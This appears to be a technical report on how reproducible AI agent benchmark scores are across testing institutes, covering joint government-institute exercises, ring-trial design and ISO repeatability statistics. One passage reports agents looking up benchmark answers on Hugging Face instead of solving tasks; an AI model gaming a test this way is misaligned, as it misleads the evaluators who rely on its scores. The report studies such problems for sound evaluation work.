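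The detailed results are more credible than the summary because several analyses agree with them. The summary probably has the letters of Models E and F swapped. The hierarchical model found a significant decline for Model E and none for Model F. A separate analysis of Intercode found that Model E's average score fell by about 39% in relative terms as temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while the number of different commands it tried more than doubled.

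The researchers also suggest that the models differed because Model F had two further sampling settings that prevented it from choosing very unlikely tokens at any temperature. One limited it to the 64 most likely tokens, and the other to the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. Model E had no such restrictions. A laboratory that copied the temperature from the shared baseline but left out these settings might have recorded a decline for Model F too.

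### Faults in the sandbox

Seah and colleagues searched the Intercode transcripts for phrases such as "Internal Server Error" and "Timeout", which can indicate a sandbox fault, and found them in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The blog post describes this as faults on "13-40% of tasks that they failed", but the figures are percentages of attempts, not tasks, and cover only one of the two benchmarks.

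Some of the faults were real. Both models failed all ten attempts at one task that required a file from the internet. The sandbox couldn't find the server, although the researchers could download the file in an ordinary browser. In another task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

A keyword search can't show how many other failures had such a cause, because a word like "timeout" may appear when a server is down or when the agent has started a calculation that would take years. When the researchers instead scanned the transcripts with a language model, they found a broadly similar pattern of problems for both models, so the threefold difference may partly reflect how the two agents worked.

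By a rough calculation from the Intercode success rates given above for the standard prompt, about 17% of all Model F's attempts and 4% of Model E's would have failed with one of these phrases in the transcript. If all of those attempts had otherwise succeeded, Model F would have caught up with Model E. That assumption is surely too generous, but the ranking of the two models depends partly on faults that nobody fully diagnosed. Seah and colleagues recommend checking that every task can be solved and considering whether to exclude tasks that repeatedly fail because of the sandbox.

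### Why the agent exercise was not a ring trial

After the baseline, each institute varied different settings, so the effect of a setting cannot be separated from differences between institutes. For example, if one institute ran all the high-temperature tests and its server also cut responses short, the lower scores would look like an effect of temperature. Separating the two would require several institutes to run the same variations.

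The network has published no estimate of the variance between institutes in agent scores. Neither the blog post nor the full report gives baseline scores by institute, and the hierarchical model has no term for the institute. The baseline runs could have provided a small ring trial. The report says they were a way to ensure consistent set-ups across the institutes, which suggests that more than one institute ran them. With 119 tasks and ten attempts at each, even three institutes would have produced useful data.

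Even if it had, the figure would probably have been lower than for fully independent laboratories. The institutes used Inspect, the UK institute suggested code for connecting to the models, and the Cybench tasks and agents came from a US government implementation. Sharing software is a sensible way to reduce differences, but a comparison then can't measure how much the software contributes to them.

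The main aim of the exercise was to improve testing methods, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). None of this therefore makes the exercise a failure, and it did identify settings and faults that a ring trial would need to control.

The network does not seem to have published another joint exercise since. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined each institute's role in all three exercises and found no later one. But two of the network's members went on to run a test that comes closer to a ring trial.

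### Korea and Singapore run the same agent tasks

*Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (Singapore AISI, January 2026) reported a joint test with the Korean institute. The agents did ordinary office and customer-service work, such as handling refunds or preparing for a new employee's first day, and had to avoid disclosing sensitive data. Each institute ran the same three models on 11 scenarios, ten times each, for a total of 660 runs. The best model completed 39.4% of its runs fully correctly and safely in Singapore's set-up and 8.2% in Korea's. Both institutes ranked the models in the same order, and they attributed the difference in scores to the set-up and the scaffolds.

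They then revised the test and ran it again. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) describe this second round in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Each institute designed six scenarios, and both ran all 12 with the same three models, ten times each. They agreed on the scaffold's main features and used the same grading criteria and the same language model as grader.

The Singaporean and Korean institutes built their testing software independently, partly to see whether that would change the findings. Singapore used an in-house system, and Korea built on Inspect. Singapore mostly used local copies of outside services, while Korea connected to some live ones, such as a Slack workspace. Singapore stopped each run after 60 steps and Korea after 150 messages. These limits are not equivalent because one step can include several messages.

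The table below shows the share of runs that met every criterion for correctness and safety. Singapore's published percentages exclude runs that exceeded its limit. The last column includes those runs as failures.

| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs | Gap | Gap with stopped runs as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Singapore's six | B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 23.3 | 23.3 |
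| Singapore's six | C | 23.3% | 26.7% | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Korea's six | B | 36.4% | 31.7% | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| Korea's six | C | 19.2% | 18.3% | 0.9 | −1.7 |

Five of the six gaps are less than 5 points. Each percentage comes from at most 60 runs, so two identical set-ups could easily differ by 10 points by chance. On Korea's scenarios, much of the difference comes from 17 runs that Singapore stopped and excluded. Counting them as failures brings the two institutes within 2 points of each other for every model.

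Model B's 23-point gap on Singapore's scenarios is too large to dismiss as chance. The gap is in whether the agent finished the work, since nearly all of Model B's runs on these scenarios were fully safe at both institutes. The gap is smaller, at 5.7 points, for individual correctness criteria, of which Model B met 91.3% in Singapore's runs and 85.6% in Korea's. A run has about five of these criteria and must meet all of them to count as fully correct, so a few extra misses spread over many runs can greatly lower the share of fully correct runs.

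Institutes can also agree closely on a combined score but disagree about its parts. On Korea's scenarios, the institutes were less than a point apart on Model C's combined score, but Model C was fully correct in 65.4% of the runs that Singapore counted and in 50.0% of Korea's. Adding Singapore's stopped runs back as failures lowers its figure to 56.7% and removes more than half of the gap.

Differences in how the institutes simulated users may have contributed to Model B's lower score in Korea. Both had a language model play the customer or employee. Singapore's software passed messages between the agent and the user. In Korea's system, the agent had to call a tool to ask the user a question, so an agent that seldom called it would have learned less. Baek and colleagues did not test this explanation.

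The simulated user also went wrong at times. In one run, it invented a flight confirmation after the agent said it could not verify the booking. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, mostly with Model B, it began to behave like an assistant, though the researchers saw no effect on the scores. Because the simulated user is part of the test, two laboratories that prompt it differently give the agent slightly different tasks.

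Grading is a less likely explanation for Model B's gap. Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the grader on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. For Model B on Singapore's scenarios, agreement in Korea's runs was 96.7%, so grading errors could explain some of the difference but probably not all of it. The samples were small, however, and some disagreements were about interpretation. For example, when an agent read only the titles of some issue reports and never opened the confidential text, the grader judged that it had protected the data, but the human reviewer thought the run had not tested this.

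Baek and colleagues conclude that results are difficult to reproduce with independently built systems, even after both sides have tried to align them. Their data support this for Model B, but each institute used only its own system, so the data can't show whether the institutes or their software caused the gap. In ISO's terms, the study compared two methods as much as two laboratories. Two institutes are also too few to estimate well how much laboratories in general would differ.

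The gaps were mostly smaller than in January, and the revisions may have helped. However, the institutes had also changed the scenarios and models, so comparing the two rounds can't show how much the better alignment contributed.

### The guidance that followed

The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published its first guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) separates scoring from how a model produces its answers. Evaluators should always score answers the same way, but whether they should also use identical prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn. The pilot's two gaps fit this distinction well.

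The document does not cover agent evaluations, although it notes that many of its recommendations also apply to them. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

NAAIMES also advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and to investigate large discrepancies. This is a good way to find broken set-ups, and it would probably have exposed the problem with Singapore's first GSM8K result. But a laboratory that looks for faults only when its score is unexpected will tend to correct errors that move the score away from the published figure and keep those that move it closer. If several laboratories do this, their results will agree more closely than their methods justify. In a ring trial, each laboratory would therefore need to check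 its set-up and submit its result before seeing anyone else's.

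## Designing a ring trial for agent evaluations

Nobody appears to have published a ring trial of agent scores. Searches of preprints and the web up to early December 2026 found none. The comparison between Singapore and Korea comes closest, but it included only two laboratories.

Anyone organising such a trial therefore has to adapt a procedure from other fields. ISO/IEC 17043, the proficiency-testing standard, notes that organisers of method studies can also use many of its planning and operating requirements. CIPAC, an international body for pesticide analysis, has a flow chart for its own method studies, in which the coordinator chooses the method, runs a pilot, recruits laboratories and sends out samples with a deadline. The coordinator then deals with missing data and outliers, calculates repeatability and reproducibility, and judges whether the method is suitable.

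The middle column of the table below gives ISO/IEC's rules for proficiency tests. The right-hand column gives proposed adaptations, which are not part of any standard.

| Step | Rule for proficiency tests | Proposed adaptation for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A written plan with objectives and design, before the start | One named measurand, such as the success rate of a fixed system on 100 listed tasks |
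| Test items | Evidence that items are alike and stay stable | Checksums for weights, tasks and containers; reference runs before and after the round |
| Protocol | Detailed written instructions, including how to report results | Limits on tokens, turns and time; rules for retries and crashes |
| Laboratories | Criteria for taking part; confidential identities | Code numbers; no identifying details in shared rollouts |
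| Pilot | Optional, for example when the organiser lacks data for a statistical design | About 160 rollouts on tasks outside the main set |
| Records | Original responses, and enough detail to repeat the work if possible | Every rollout, including crashed and abandoned ones |
| Analysis | Statistical methods and treatment of outliers, set out in advance | An analyst who sees only code numbers until the calculations are complete |

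### From the purpose to the locked analysis

The organiser first has to write down what the trial should measure. One useful purpose is to find out how much scores differ between competent laboratories testing the same fixed system on the same tasks. The measurand is then the system's success rate. If the purpose is instead to find out how closely published scores for a model agree, the laboratories need to use their own scaffolds.

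The written procedure has to specify every setting that has shifted scores in earlier comparisons, including the sampling settings, the API, network access, all limits, and what happens after a crash. One way to check the procedure is to have engineers at two organisations configure the evaluation from it without asking questions. Any difference between their settings points to a gap in the instructions.

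Software can enforce part of the protocol. *Roller* (2026), a system for collecting rollouts from many models and scaffolds, creates a "run lock" that ties each run to its task files, model and scaffold settings, and exact container images. It identifies the task files by checksum, a short code that is computed from a file's contents and changes if they change. When someone resumes a run, the software checks the run against the lock before reusing earlier results.

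Recruiting laboratories may be harder than in chemistry. According to Eurachem, the general standard for testing laboratories requires them to take part in proficiency tests or other comparisons, whereas an agent trial would probably depend on volunteers. Government institutes are obvious candidates, but not all of those that took part in their network's joint exercises ran models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found documented model runs by eight of the network's ten members, but none by Canada or Kenya. Every participant in a ring trial has to run the whole test, so the organiser should ask for a short demonstration run before accepting a laboratory.

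Participants must also be independent. *How reproducible are methods to measure the dynamic viscoelastic properties* (Bonfiglio, Pompoli and colleagues, 2018) reports a ring trial of porous materials such as those used for noise control. The 20 participating organisations were counted as 14 laboratories because some had teamed up to share equipment and expertise. Two laboratories that evaluate agents using the same provider, cloud service and configuration file are likewise closer to one laboratory than to two.

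The same trial named its participants but gave each a random number in the results. Such numbers protect agent laboratories less well, because rollouts can contain user names, file paths and server addresses, and a company's scaffold may be recognisable from its prompt. ISO/IEC allows publication for academic purposes only if nobody can identify a participant, even by inference. An organiser who wants to publish rollouts therefore has to remove these details or ask the laboratories to waive confidentiality.

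IUPAC, the international chemistry union, advises in its *Protocol for the design, conduct and interpretation of collaborative studies* that a method should work well in at least one laboratory before a collaborative study begins, so that an expensive study is not wasted on an untested method. Zhu and Zhang made almost 53,000 requests in their tests of hosted judges, and estimate that a pilot with about 2% as many would have shown that their thresholds could not be met.

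A pilot that is 2% the size of an 8,000-rollout trial has 160 rollouts, enough for two laboratories to run two models twice on each of 20 tasks. It can reveal unclear instructions and broken tasks, but it cannot estimate the spread between laboratories. Its tasks should stay out of the main trial because the pilot laboratories will have studied them.

In the main trial, each laboratory submits every rollout with the raw model responses, software versions and final state of the sandbox. If the plan calls for 1,000 rollouts and a laboratory sends 973, it has to account for the other 27. Full records also help find problems that don't show up in the scores. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search their logs and found agents looking up the benchmark's answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, instead of solving the tasks.

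The organiser should finish and lock the analysis program before anyone links code numbers to names. Otherwise, an analyst who knows that a low score belongs to a respected institute may look harder for a reason to exclude it. The plan must also specify how to count crashes and timeouts. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026), an audit of a safety leaderboard for robot-control models, sets a good example of record keeping by listing every version of its analysis plan, when each was frozen, and the outcome of each main test, including those that failed or were inconclusive.

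### Test items that stay the same

ISO/IEC's definition of a test item includes data sets and "other information" as well as physical samples, so digital files qualify. Four kinds could be used in an agent trial.

| Item | What it tests | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Open model weights with a checksum | The whole evaluation, including how the laboratory runs the model | Server software, numerical precision, hardware |
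| Frozen tasks and container images | The sandbox and the laboratory's procedures | Anything the agent downloads during a run |
| Scripted agent with a known pass rate | The sandbox, grader and counting | Very little if the sandbox is offline |
| Saved rollouts | The grader and counting | The verdicts, if a language model does the grading |

Matching checksums show that two laboratories have the same weights, but server software and load can still change the model's output. The organiser therefore needs to specify the server software and run the reference system at the start, middle and end of the trial.

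ISO/IEC requires organisers to check physical items after packing them in their final form. The equivalent for tasks is to run the reference solutions in the containers that laboratories will download, with no access to files on the developer's machine. Bonfiglio and colleagues sent out slabs of material without first checking that they were alike, so the poor reproducibility they found may be partly due to differences between the slabs.

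A scripted agent carries out stored actions without a language model. If it submits correct solutions to 60 tasks and wrong ones to 30, and crashes on the remaining 10, every laboratory should find exactly 60 passes, 30 failures and 10 crashes. If a laboratory finds 58 passes, something is wrong with its sandbox or grader. If it reports a score of 67%, it has probably dropped the crashes from the denominator (60/90).

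*Agent Skills Under Change* (2026) used similar controls to check its own benchmark. Separate installations reproduced 216 control results, and the scorer caught all 48 errors the researchers had deliberately introduced. This supports using scripted controls, but it does not show how well unrelated laboratories would reproduce the control results.

Saved rollouts let a ring trial test graders without running any agent. Some proficiency testing schemes already work in a similar way, according to ISO/IEC, by sending participants a set of data to process or a stained blood film to interpret. Graders that have to replay the agent's actions need more care. In *Rewarding Success as Risk*, replays on a different type of processor did not reproduce the original robot movements exactly, so the audit excluded them. Sending the final state of the sandbox along with the rollout avoids much of this problem.

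A hosted model is a poor test item because the organiser cannot keep it fixed or verify that it hasn't changed. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights without notice. They also warn that a reseller can serve versions with different numerical precision under one name. Changing provider may not help, since median agreement ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 when Zhu and Zhang sent repeated ranking requests to four providers.

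Some ring trials need to test a model that is available only through its developer's servers, because results for an open model may not carry over to it. ISO/IEC allows unstable items if the organiser measures the instability and accounts for it. The organiser could run the same small set of tasks every day and have all laboratories test over the same dates. A change that affects every laboratory would then show up in the daily runs, but a change on only some of the provider's servers could still look like a difference between laboratories.

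### Three arms that locate the spread

The proposed design has each laboratory repeat the test in three arms, using the same tasks and model weights throughout. If each laboratory instead ran the test once in its own way, the trial would measure the spread in scores but give little indication of its source. The organiser grades all the rollouts with one program, and the saved rollouts are used to measure differences in grading separately. The standard deviations below are invented.

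| Arm | What all laboratories share | What each laboratory supplies | Standard deviation between scores | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Scaffold, sandbox and model server | Staff | 1.6 points | 2.6 |
| Own infrastructure | Scaffold | Staff, sandbox and model access | 3.0 points | 9.0 |
| Own scaffold | None of these | Staff, sandbox, model access and scaffold | 6.0 points | 36.0 |

Variances from independent sources add up, unlike standard deviations. Here, the laboratories' own infrastructure adds a variance of 6.4 (a standard deviation of 2.5 points), and their own scaffolds add 27 (5.2 points). Scaffolds therefore account for 75% of the variance in the last arm, infrastructure for 18%, and chance and staff for 7%. Laboratories that want closer agreement would do best to start by sharing a scaffold.

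If the spread of scores across laboratories in the shared arm is clearly larger than chance would produce, the laboratories must be handling the same software differently, perhaps by restarting runs that look bad. If the spread stays the same when they switch to their own infrastructure, they can probably keep using their own machines without reducing agreement.

The own-infrastructure arm changes both the sandbox and the model access, so it cannot separate their effects. The scripted agent helps because it needs a sandbox but no model. If all laboratories get the expected result from it, model access is the more likely source of the added spread, although a long run by a real agent can strain a sandbox in ways that a script does not.

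Subtracting variances also gives the wrong answer if good infrastructure and good scaffolds tend to occur at the same laboratories. With I for the effect of infrastructure and S for that of the scaffold:

Var(I + S) = Var(I) + Var(S) + 2 Cov(I, S)

The last term, the covariance, is zero if the two effects are uncorrelated. Suppose the infrastructure effect has a standard deviation of 3 points, the scaffold effect has one of 4, and their correlation is 0.5. Leaving chance aside, the total variance is 9 + 16 + 12 = 37. Subtracting the 9 for infrastructure leaves 28, so the organiser would estimate the scaffold effect's standard deviation as 5.3 points instead of 4.

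The effect of one factor can also depend on the other. For example, if a laboratory's provider often returns errors and the shared scaffold never retries a failed request, the laboratory might lose six points in the own-infrastructure arm but none with its own scaffold, which does retry. The provider then adds to the spread only in the first of these arms, so the subtraction would understate the effect of the scaffolds and could even give a negative value. A fourth arm, with each laboratory's own scaffold on the organiser's infrastructure, would reveal such interactions but require a third more rollouts.

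Scaffold and model also interact. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex and found that neither scaffold was consistently better across models. A trial with two models can show whether the spread in scores differs between them, but the result may not hold for a third.

### How many laboratories, tasks and repeats

The number of laboratories limits the trial more than anything else. IUPAC's nomenclature for such studies, published in 1994, sets a minimum of five for meaningful statistics and notes that the union's guidelines call for eight. Even eight give only a rough estimate. Suppose the standard deviation between laboratories' scores comes out at 4 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true value could lie anywhere in these ranges:

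| Laboratories | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 to 25 points |
| 5 | 2.4 to 11.5 points |
| 8 | 2.6 to 8.1 points |
| 15 | 2.9 to 6.3 points |
| 30 | 3.2 to 5.4 points |

s_R includes the differences between laboratories, so when those differences dominate, it is about as uncertain as these figures. Extra rollouts at the same eight laboratories cannot fix this, just as extra tasks could not make up for too few scaffolds in Hardy and colleagues' analysis. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) had the same problem with 10 models and 10 scaffolds. It estimated that scaffolds accounted for 14% of the variance in coding agents' ability, with an interval of 2% to 39%. ISO describes designs that can reduce the number of laboratories needed, but a handful of volunteers may still not be typical of the field.

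Comparing arms is harder still. With eight laboratories and independent results, the standard deviation in one arm must be at least about 1.95 times that in another for the difference to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. In the invented example, the rise from 3.0 to 6.0 points is just large enough, but the rise from 1.6 to 3.0 is slightly too small. Because the same laboratories take part in every arm, an analysis that compares each laboratory's results across arms may detect somewhat smaller differences.

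Repeats reduce the part of the spread that comes from chance. In the SWE-bench reruns by Bjarnason and colleagues, the median standard deviation was 1.5 points for one pass through 500 tasks. Five runs of 100 tasks also produce 500 rollouts, so chance should again contribute about 1.5 points if the tasks are similarly unpredictable, compared with about 3.4 points for one run of the 100 tasks. Scores can vary more on other benchmarks. *Accelerate Bench* reports standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points across three runs, depending on the agent. Averaging five runs would reduce the largest to about 1.7.

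If random variation has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and true differences between laboratories have a standard deviation of 3 points, a trial with eight laboratories has about a 90% chance of detecting those differences. If the true differences have a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, the chance is about 43%. A finding of "no significant difference between laboratories" would therefore be weak evidence that their scores agree to within a point or two.

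Twenty laboratories running two repeats each would use the same number of rollouts as eight laboratories running five. They would detect a 3-point spread about as often, but estimate its size more precisely. If the estimate were exactly 3 points, the 95% interval would be about 1.7 to 5.1 with 20 laboratories, compared with 1.6 to 6.7 with eight. Using more laboratories and fewer repeats is therefore statistically better, but the organiser has to find the laboratories and they have to be able to afford the set-up.

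All laboratories run the same tasks, so differences in task difficulty do not make their scores diverge. However, laboratories cannot use a task that the agent never solves to detect that one sandbox makes it harder. Tasks that agents solve about half the time are the most sensitive to differences between laboratories, and a few that they almost always solve help expose broken sandboxes. A set chosen this way may produce a larger spread than the full benchmark would, so a random sample of tasks is safer for estimating s_R for a published benchmark.

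### A worked budget

If eight laboratories each run 100 tasks five times with two models, each arm requires 8,000 rollouts. Based on Kapoor and colleagues' figures, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's rollouts in 2025 cost an average of $1.84 each. At that price, one arm costs about $14,700, or $1,840 per laboratory, and all three arms cost about $44,200.

The true cost could be very different. The average covers models whose prices per token differed more than a hundredfold, from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Claude Opus 4.1. Laboratories that run open weights themselves pay for rented processors instead of tokens. Tasks have also become longer. All the leaderboard's rollouts together used 2.5 billion tokens, about 115,000 each, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 alone used 21.6 billion in its run on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

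Staff time may cost as much as the rollouts. Kapoor and colleagues report that, before they built their shared evaluation harness, setting up one benchmark could take a person-week. If an engineer costs $100,000 a year, one week at each of eight laboratories would cost about $15,400, slightly more than the rollouts for one arm. The own-scaffold arm could need further work to connect each scaffold to the tasks.

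An organiser with less money should cut the number of repeats before cutting the number of laboratories. Running two repeats would lower the cost of an arm to about $5,900. Dropping the own-scaffold arm would also reduce the number of rollouts by a third, which makes sense if the trial is only meant to study one fixed system.

### Collusion, tuning, leaks and drop-outs

If laboratories can see one another's scores before submitting their own, s_R is likely to be too small. ISO/IEC requires a procedure for handling suspected collusion or falsified results, and warns that collusion is more likely when an item travels from one participant to the next. With digital items, the organiser can reduce this risk by releasing them to everyone at once and setting a single deadline.

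Full rollouts make copying easier to detect. Repeated runs of the same agent usually diverge early, so two long rollouts with identical text would be suspicious. The organiser can also check rollouts from the shared arm against the model server's log. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes checking for invented results by having an independent evaluator rerun 2% of submissions, covering every organisation at least once per cycle. With eight submissions, 2% is less than one, so a ring trial would do better to rerun a few tasks from each laboratory.

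The main risk in the own-scaffold arm is that a laboratory that has seen the tasks in another arm can tune its scaffold to them. Each laboratory should therefore deposit a fixed copy of its scaffold, with a checksum, before it receives the tasks. The organiser can then vary the order of the arms between laboratories, so that changes over time do not affect one arm more than another.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) describes a stricter ideal for comparing models: tests stay secret until the evaluation, all models take them at the same time, and nobody uses them again. The paper describes this as extremely demanding for test writers. In a ring trial, secrecy ends once the laboratories have the tasks, but open weights offer some protection because a model cannot have trained on tasks written after its weights were fixed. An agent with internet access could still find leaked answers.

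A leak that reaches every laboratory raises all the scores but may hardly affect their spread, unless it pushes the scores close to 100%. A leak that reaches only one laboratory looks like a difference between laboratories. Before reusing tasks in a later round, an organiser should rerun the reference system, in line with ISO/IEC's rule that organisers confirm the values of retained items before sending them out again.

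Unequal budgets can have a similar effect. A richer laboratory might pay for a faster provider, allow longer runs or repeat failed runs without reporting it. The protocol should set the number of attempts and the limits on tokens and turns, and allow enough time that a slow provider rarely causes a run to fail. A shared fund for model costs would help smaller laboratories complete the same work.

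Drop-outs reduce precision and can bias the result. With six laboratories instead of eight, the upper end of the 95% interval rises from about 2.0 to 2.5 times the estimated standard deviation. The laboratories that leave may also be those that had the most trouble running the test, in which case the remaining scores agree better than the whole group's would have. Recruiting ten laboratories to finish with eight preserves precision but does not prevent this bias. The organiser should therefore report why each laboratory left and include any rollouts it completed.

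Some laboratories may return only part of the work. In the porous-materials trial by Bonfiglio and colleagues, not every laboratory could measure Poisson's ratio, which describes how a material bulges when compressed, and several assumed a value for it. An agent laboratory might similarly skip tasks that its sandbox cannot run. Comparing laboratories only on the tasks they all completed keeps the comparison fair, but it removes the tasks on which their sandboxes differ most. The plan should therefore include two results, one for the common tasks and one that counts a task as failed if the laboratory's sandbox could not run it.

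## Calculating repeatability and reproducibility from pass-or-fail results

After a ring trial, the organiser estimates s_r and s_R from thousands of passes and failures. ISO 5725-2 gives the standard calculation. ISO reissued it in December 2025, mainly to correct typing errors and update references, so the 2019 formulas still apply.

The calculation uses a simple model of a test result:

y = m + B + e

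Here y is the score from one run through all the tasks, and m is the general mean across laboratories. B is the amount by which one laboratory's results tend to lie above or below that mean, and it stays the same from run to run. The random error e changes with every run. The variance of e is the repeatability variance, s_r², and the variance of B is the between-laboratory variance, s_L². Their sum is the reproducibility variance:

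s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

### Thirty runs at six laboratories

In this invented data set, six laboratories each run the same system on the same 100 tasks five times.

| Laboratory | Scores in five runs (%) | Mean | Variance within the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61, 65, 59, 62, 63 | 62 | 5.0 |
| B | 60, 55, 58, 61, 56 | 58 | 6.5 |
| C | 66, 62, 69, 68, 65 | 66 | 7.5 |
| D | 57, 53, 55, 53, 57 | 55 | 4.0 |
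| E | 62, 67, 63, 59, 64 | 63 | 8.5 |
| F | 51, 47, 53, 51, 48 | 50 | 6.0 |

The six variances in the last column average 6.25. This is s_r², so the repeatability standard deviation s_r is 2.5 points. Averaging makes sense only if the laboratories are about equally variable, as they are here.

The six means average 59% and have a variance of 34.4. Part of this variance is chance, because a mean of five runs still contains a fifth of the variance of a single run. Subtracting that part leaves the variance due to the laboratories themselves:

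s_L² = 34.4 − 6.25/5 = 33.15

s_R² = 33.15 + 6.25 = 39.4

Taking square roots gives an s_L of 5.8 points and an s_R of 6.3 points. Differences between laboratories account for 84% of the reproducibility variance, so rerunning the test would do little to reduce the differences between these laboratories' scores. When laboratories hardly differ, the subtraction can give a negative s_L² by chance, which ISO sets to zero. If some laboratories complete fewer runs than others, the standard has a weighted version of the formulas.

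In this example s_R is 2.5 times s_r. In Bonfiglio and colleagues' ring trial of porous materials, the ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 8.5 across two properties of five materials. But those laboratories used different measuring techniques, and the researchers acknowledge that ISO's calculation cannot easily separate the effect of the technique from that of the laboratory.

### What the limits allow a reader to conclude

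The standard deviation of one result can be used to calculate how far apart two scores can be before chance and ordinary laboratory differences stop being a good explanation. The difference between two independent results has a standard deviation √2 times that of one result. If results follow a normal distribution, 95% of differences are smaller than 1.96 times that figure, or 2.77 times the standard deviation of one result. ISO rounds 2.77 to 2.8 as a rule of thumb for non-statisticians.

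The repeatability limit is 2.8 × s_r and the reproducibility limit is 2.8 × s_R. ISO also has formulas for comparing averages and for comparing a result with a fixed value. For the six laboratories they give:

| Comparison | Limit in points |
|---|---|
| Two single runs at one laboratory | 7.0 |
| Two means of five runs at one laboratory | 3.1 |
| Two single runs at different laboratories | 17.6 |
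| Two means of five runs at different laboratories | 16.4 |
| One laboratory's mean of five runs and a fixed value | 11.6 |
| The mean of all six laboratories and a fixed value | 4.7 |

If a laboratory reruns a system it has not changed and the score moves by more than 7 points, chance is an unlikely explanation. The provider may have updated the model, or a sandbox may have begun to fail. A smaller movement gives no reason to think anything has changed, although a small change could still have occurred.

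When two laboratories each report one run, a gap of less than 17.6 points is within the method's ordinary spread. It does not show that either laboratory made a mistake or, if they tested different systems, that one system is better. The scores of 46% and 54% in the earlier threshold example could have come from the same system.

A gap of more than 17.6 points should be investigated, but it does not show which laboratory is wrong. ISO says to treat all the measurements behind the difference as suspect.

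Extra runs help much more within a laboratory than between laboratories. Averaging five runs cuts the repeatability limit from 7.0 to 3.1 points but the reproducibility limit only from 17.6 to 16.4, and even an unlimited number of runs would leave the reproducibility limit at 16.1. Anyone comparing two systems should therefore have one laboratory test both. The 7-point limit then applies to single runs, if the laboratory's set-up shifts both systems' scores by the same amount. Earlier comparisons of scaffolds give some reason to doubt that it always does.

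These limits apply to a pair of results chosen in advance. Five runs contain ten possible pairs, and the largest difference among them will exceed 7 points fairly often. For the range of five runs at one laboratory, ISO replaces the factor 2.8 with 3.9, which gives a limit of 9.8 points. The range at each of the six laboratories is within this limit.

The last two rows of the table apply when a score is compared with a threshold. Suppose a rule applies if laboratories would score 50% or more on average. Laboratory B's mean of 58% is 8 points above the threshold, but it would need to be 11.6 points above to show that the rule applies. The average of all six laboratories, 59%, is 9 points above the threshold and needs to be only 4.7 points above.

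### How far to trust an estimate from six laboratories

ISO defines its limits as if s_r and s_R were the true values, because it assumes they come from a full precision study with an appreciable number of results. That assumption is weak with only six laboratories.

To help plan a trial, ISO gives a formula for how far an estimated standard deviation is likely to fall from its true value. With six laboratories, five runs each and a true s_R 2.5 times the true s_r, the estimate of s_R has about a 95% chance of falling within 54% of the true value. The margin for s_r is smaller, at 28%, because every laboratory's repeat runs contribute to the estimate.

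ISO warns against using this planning formula to calculate confidence limits once the results are in. A standard method for sums of variances gives a 95% interval of about 4.3 to 14.6 points for the true s_R in the invented trial. The corresponding range for the reproducibility limit is about 12 to 41 points. Reporting the estimated limit of 17.6 points without this range would make it look more precise than it is.

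The same problem affects the comparison with the 50% threshold. The spread between laboratories is estimated from six means, and using the t-distribution to allow for this widens the margin on their average from 4.7 to 6.2 points. The average of 59% is still above the threshold by more than this margin.

### Why the simple binomial formula gives the wrong spread

Many evaluators calculate an error margin from a single run with the binomial formula, which treats every task as a toss of the same biased coin. If p is the success rate and T is the number of tasks, the standard deviation of the score is:

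√(p(1 − p)/T)

With p at 0.59 and 100 tasks, this gives 4.9 points. The laboratories' repeated runs varied by only 2.5 points.

The formula overestimates the standard deviation because the tasks differ in difficulty and every run uses the same ones. Suppose an agent always solves 47 of the 100 tasks, never solves 28 and solves the other 25 half the time. Its average score is 59.5%, and the binomial formula again gives 4.9 points. But only the 25 uncertain tasks can change the score from one run to the next. The number of those it solves has a variance of 25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25, so the score has a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

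More generally, if V is the variance of the success rates of the individual tasks, the variance of a run on fixed tasks is:

(p(1 − p) − V)/T

For a given average score, the more the tasks differ in difficulty, the less the score varies between runs, so the average alone is not enough to determine a test's repeatability. NIST's *New Report* gives an example from two groups of questions in BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on both groups. The models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question on word problems about small tables than on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. The table problems also differed more in difficulty. The binomial formula would give both groups the same spread if they had the same number of questions.

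Using the binomial figure to compare two laboratories can hide a real difference. It would put the limit for the difference between two single runs at about 14 points (2.8 × 4.9), but the correct limit when the laboratories differ only by chance is 7 points. A 10-point gap caused by a faulty sandbox would be attributed to chance under the first limit, but not under the second.

Pass-or-fail results also vary less when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. For 100 equally difficult tasks, the binomial standard deviation is 5 points at a 50% success rate, 3 points at 90% and 1.4 points at 98%. Differences between laboratories and between scaffolds shrink near these extremes too.

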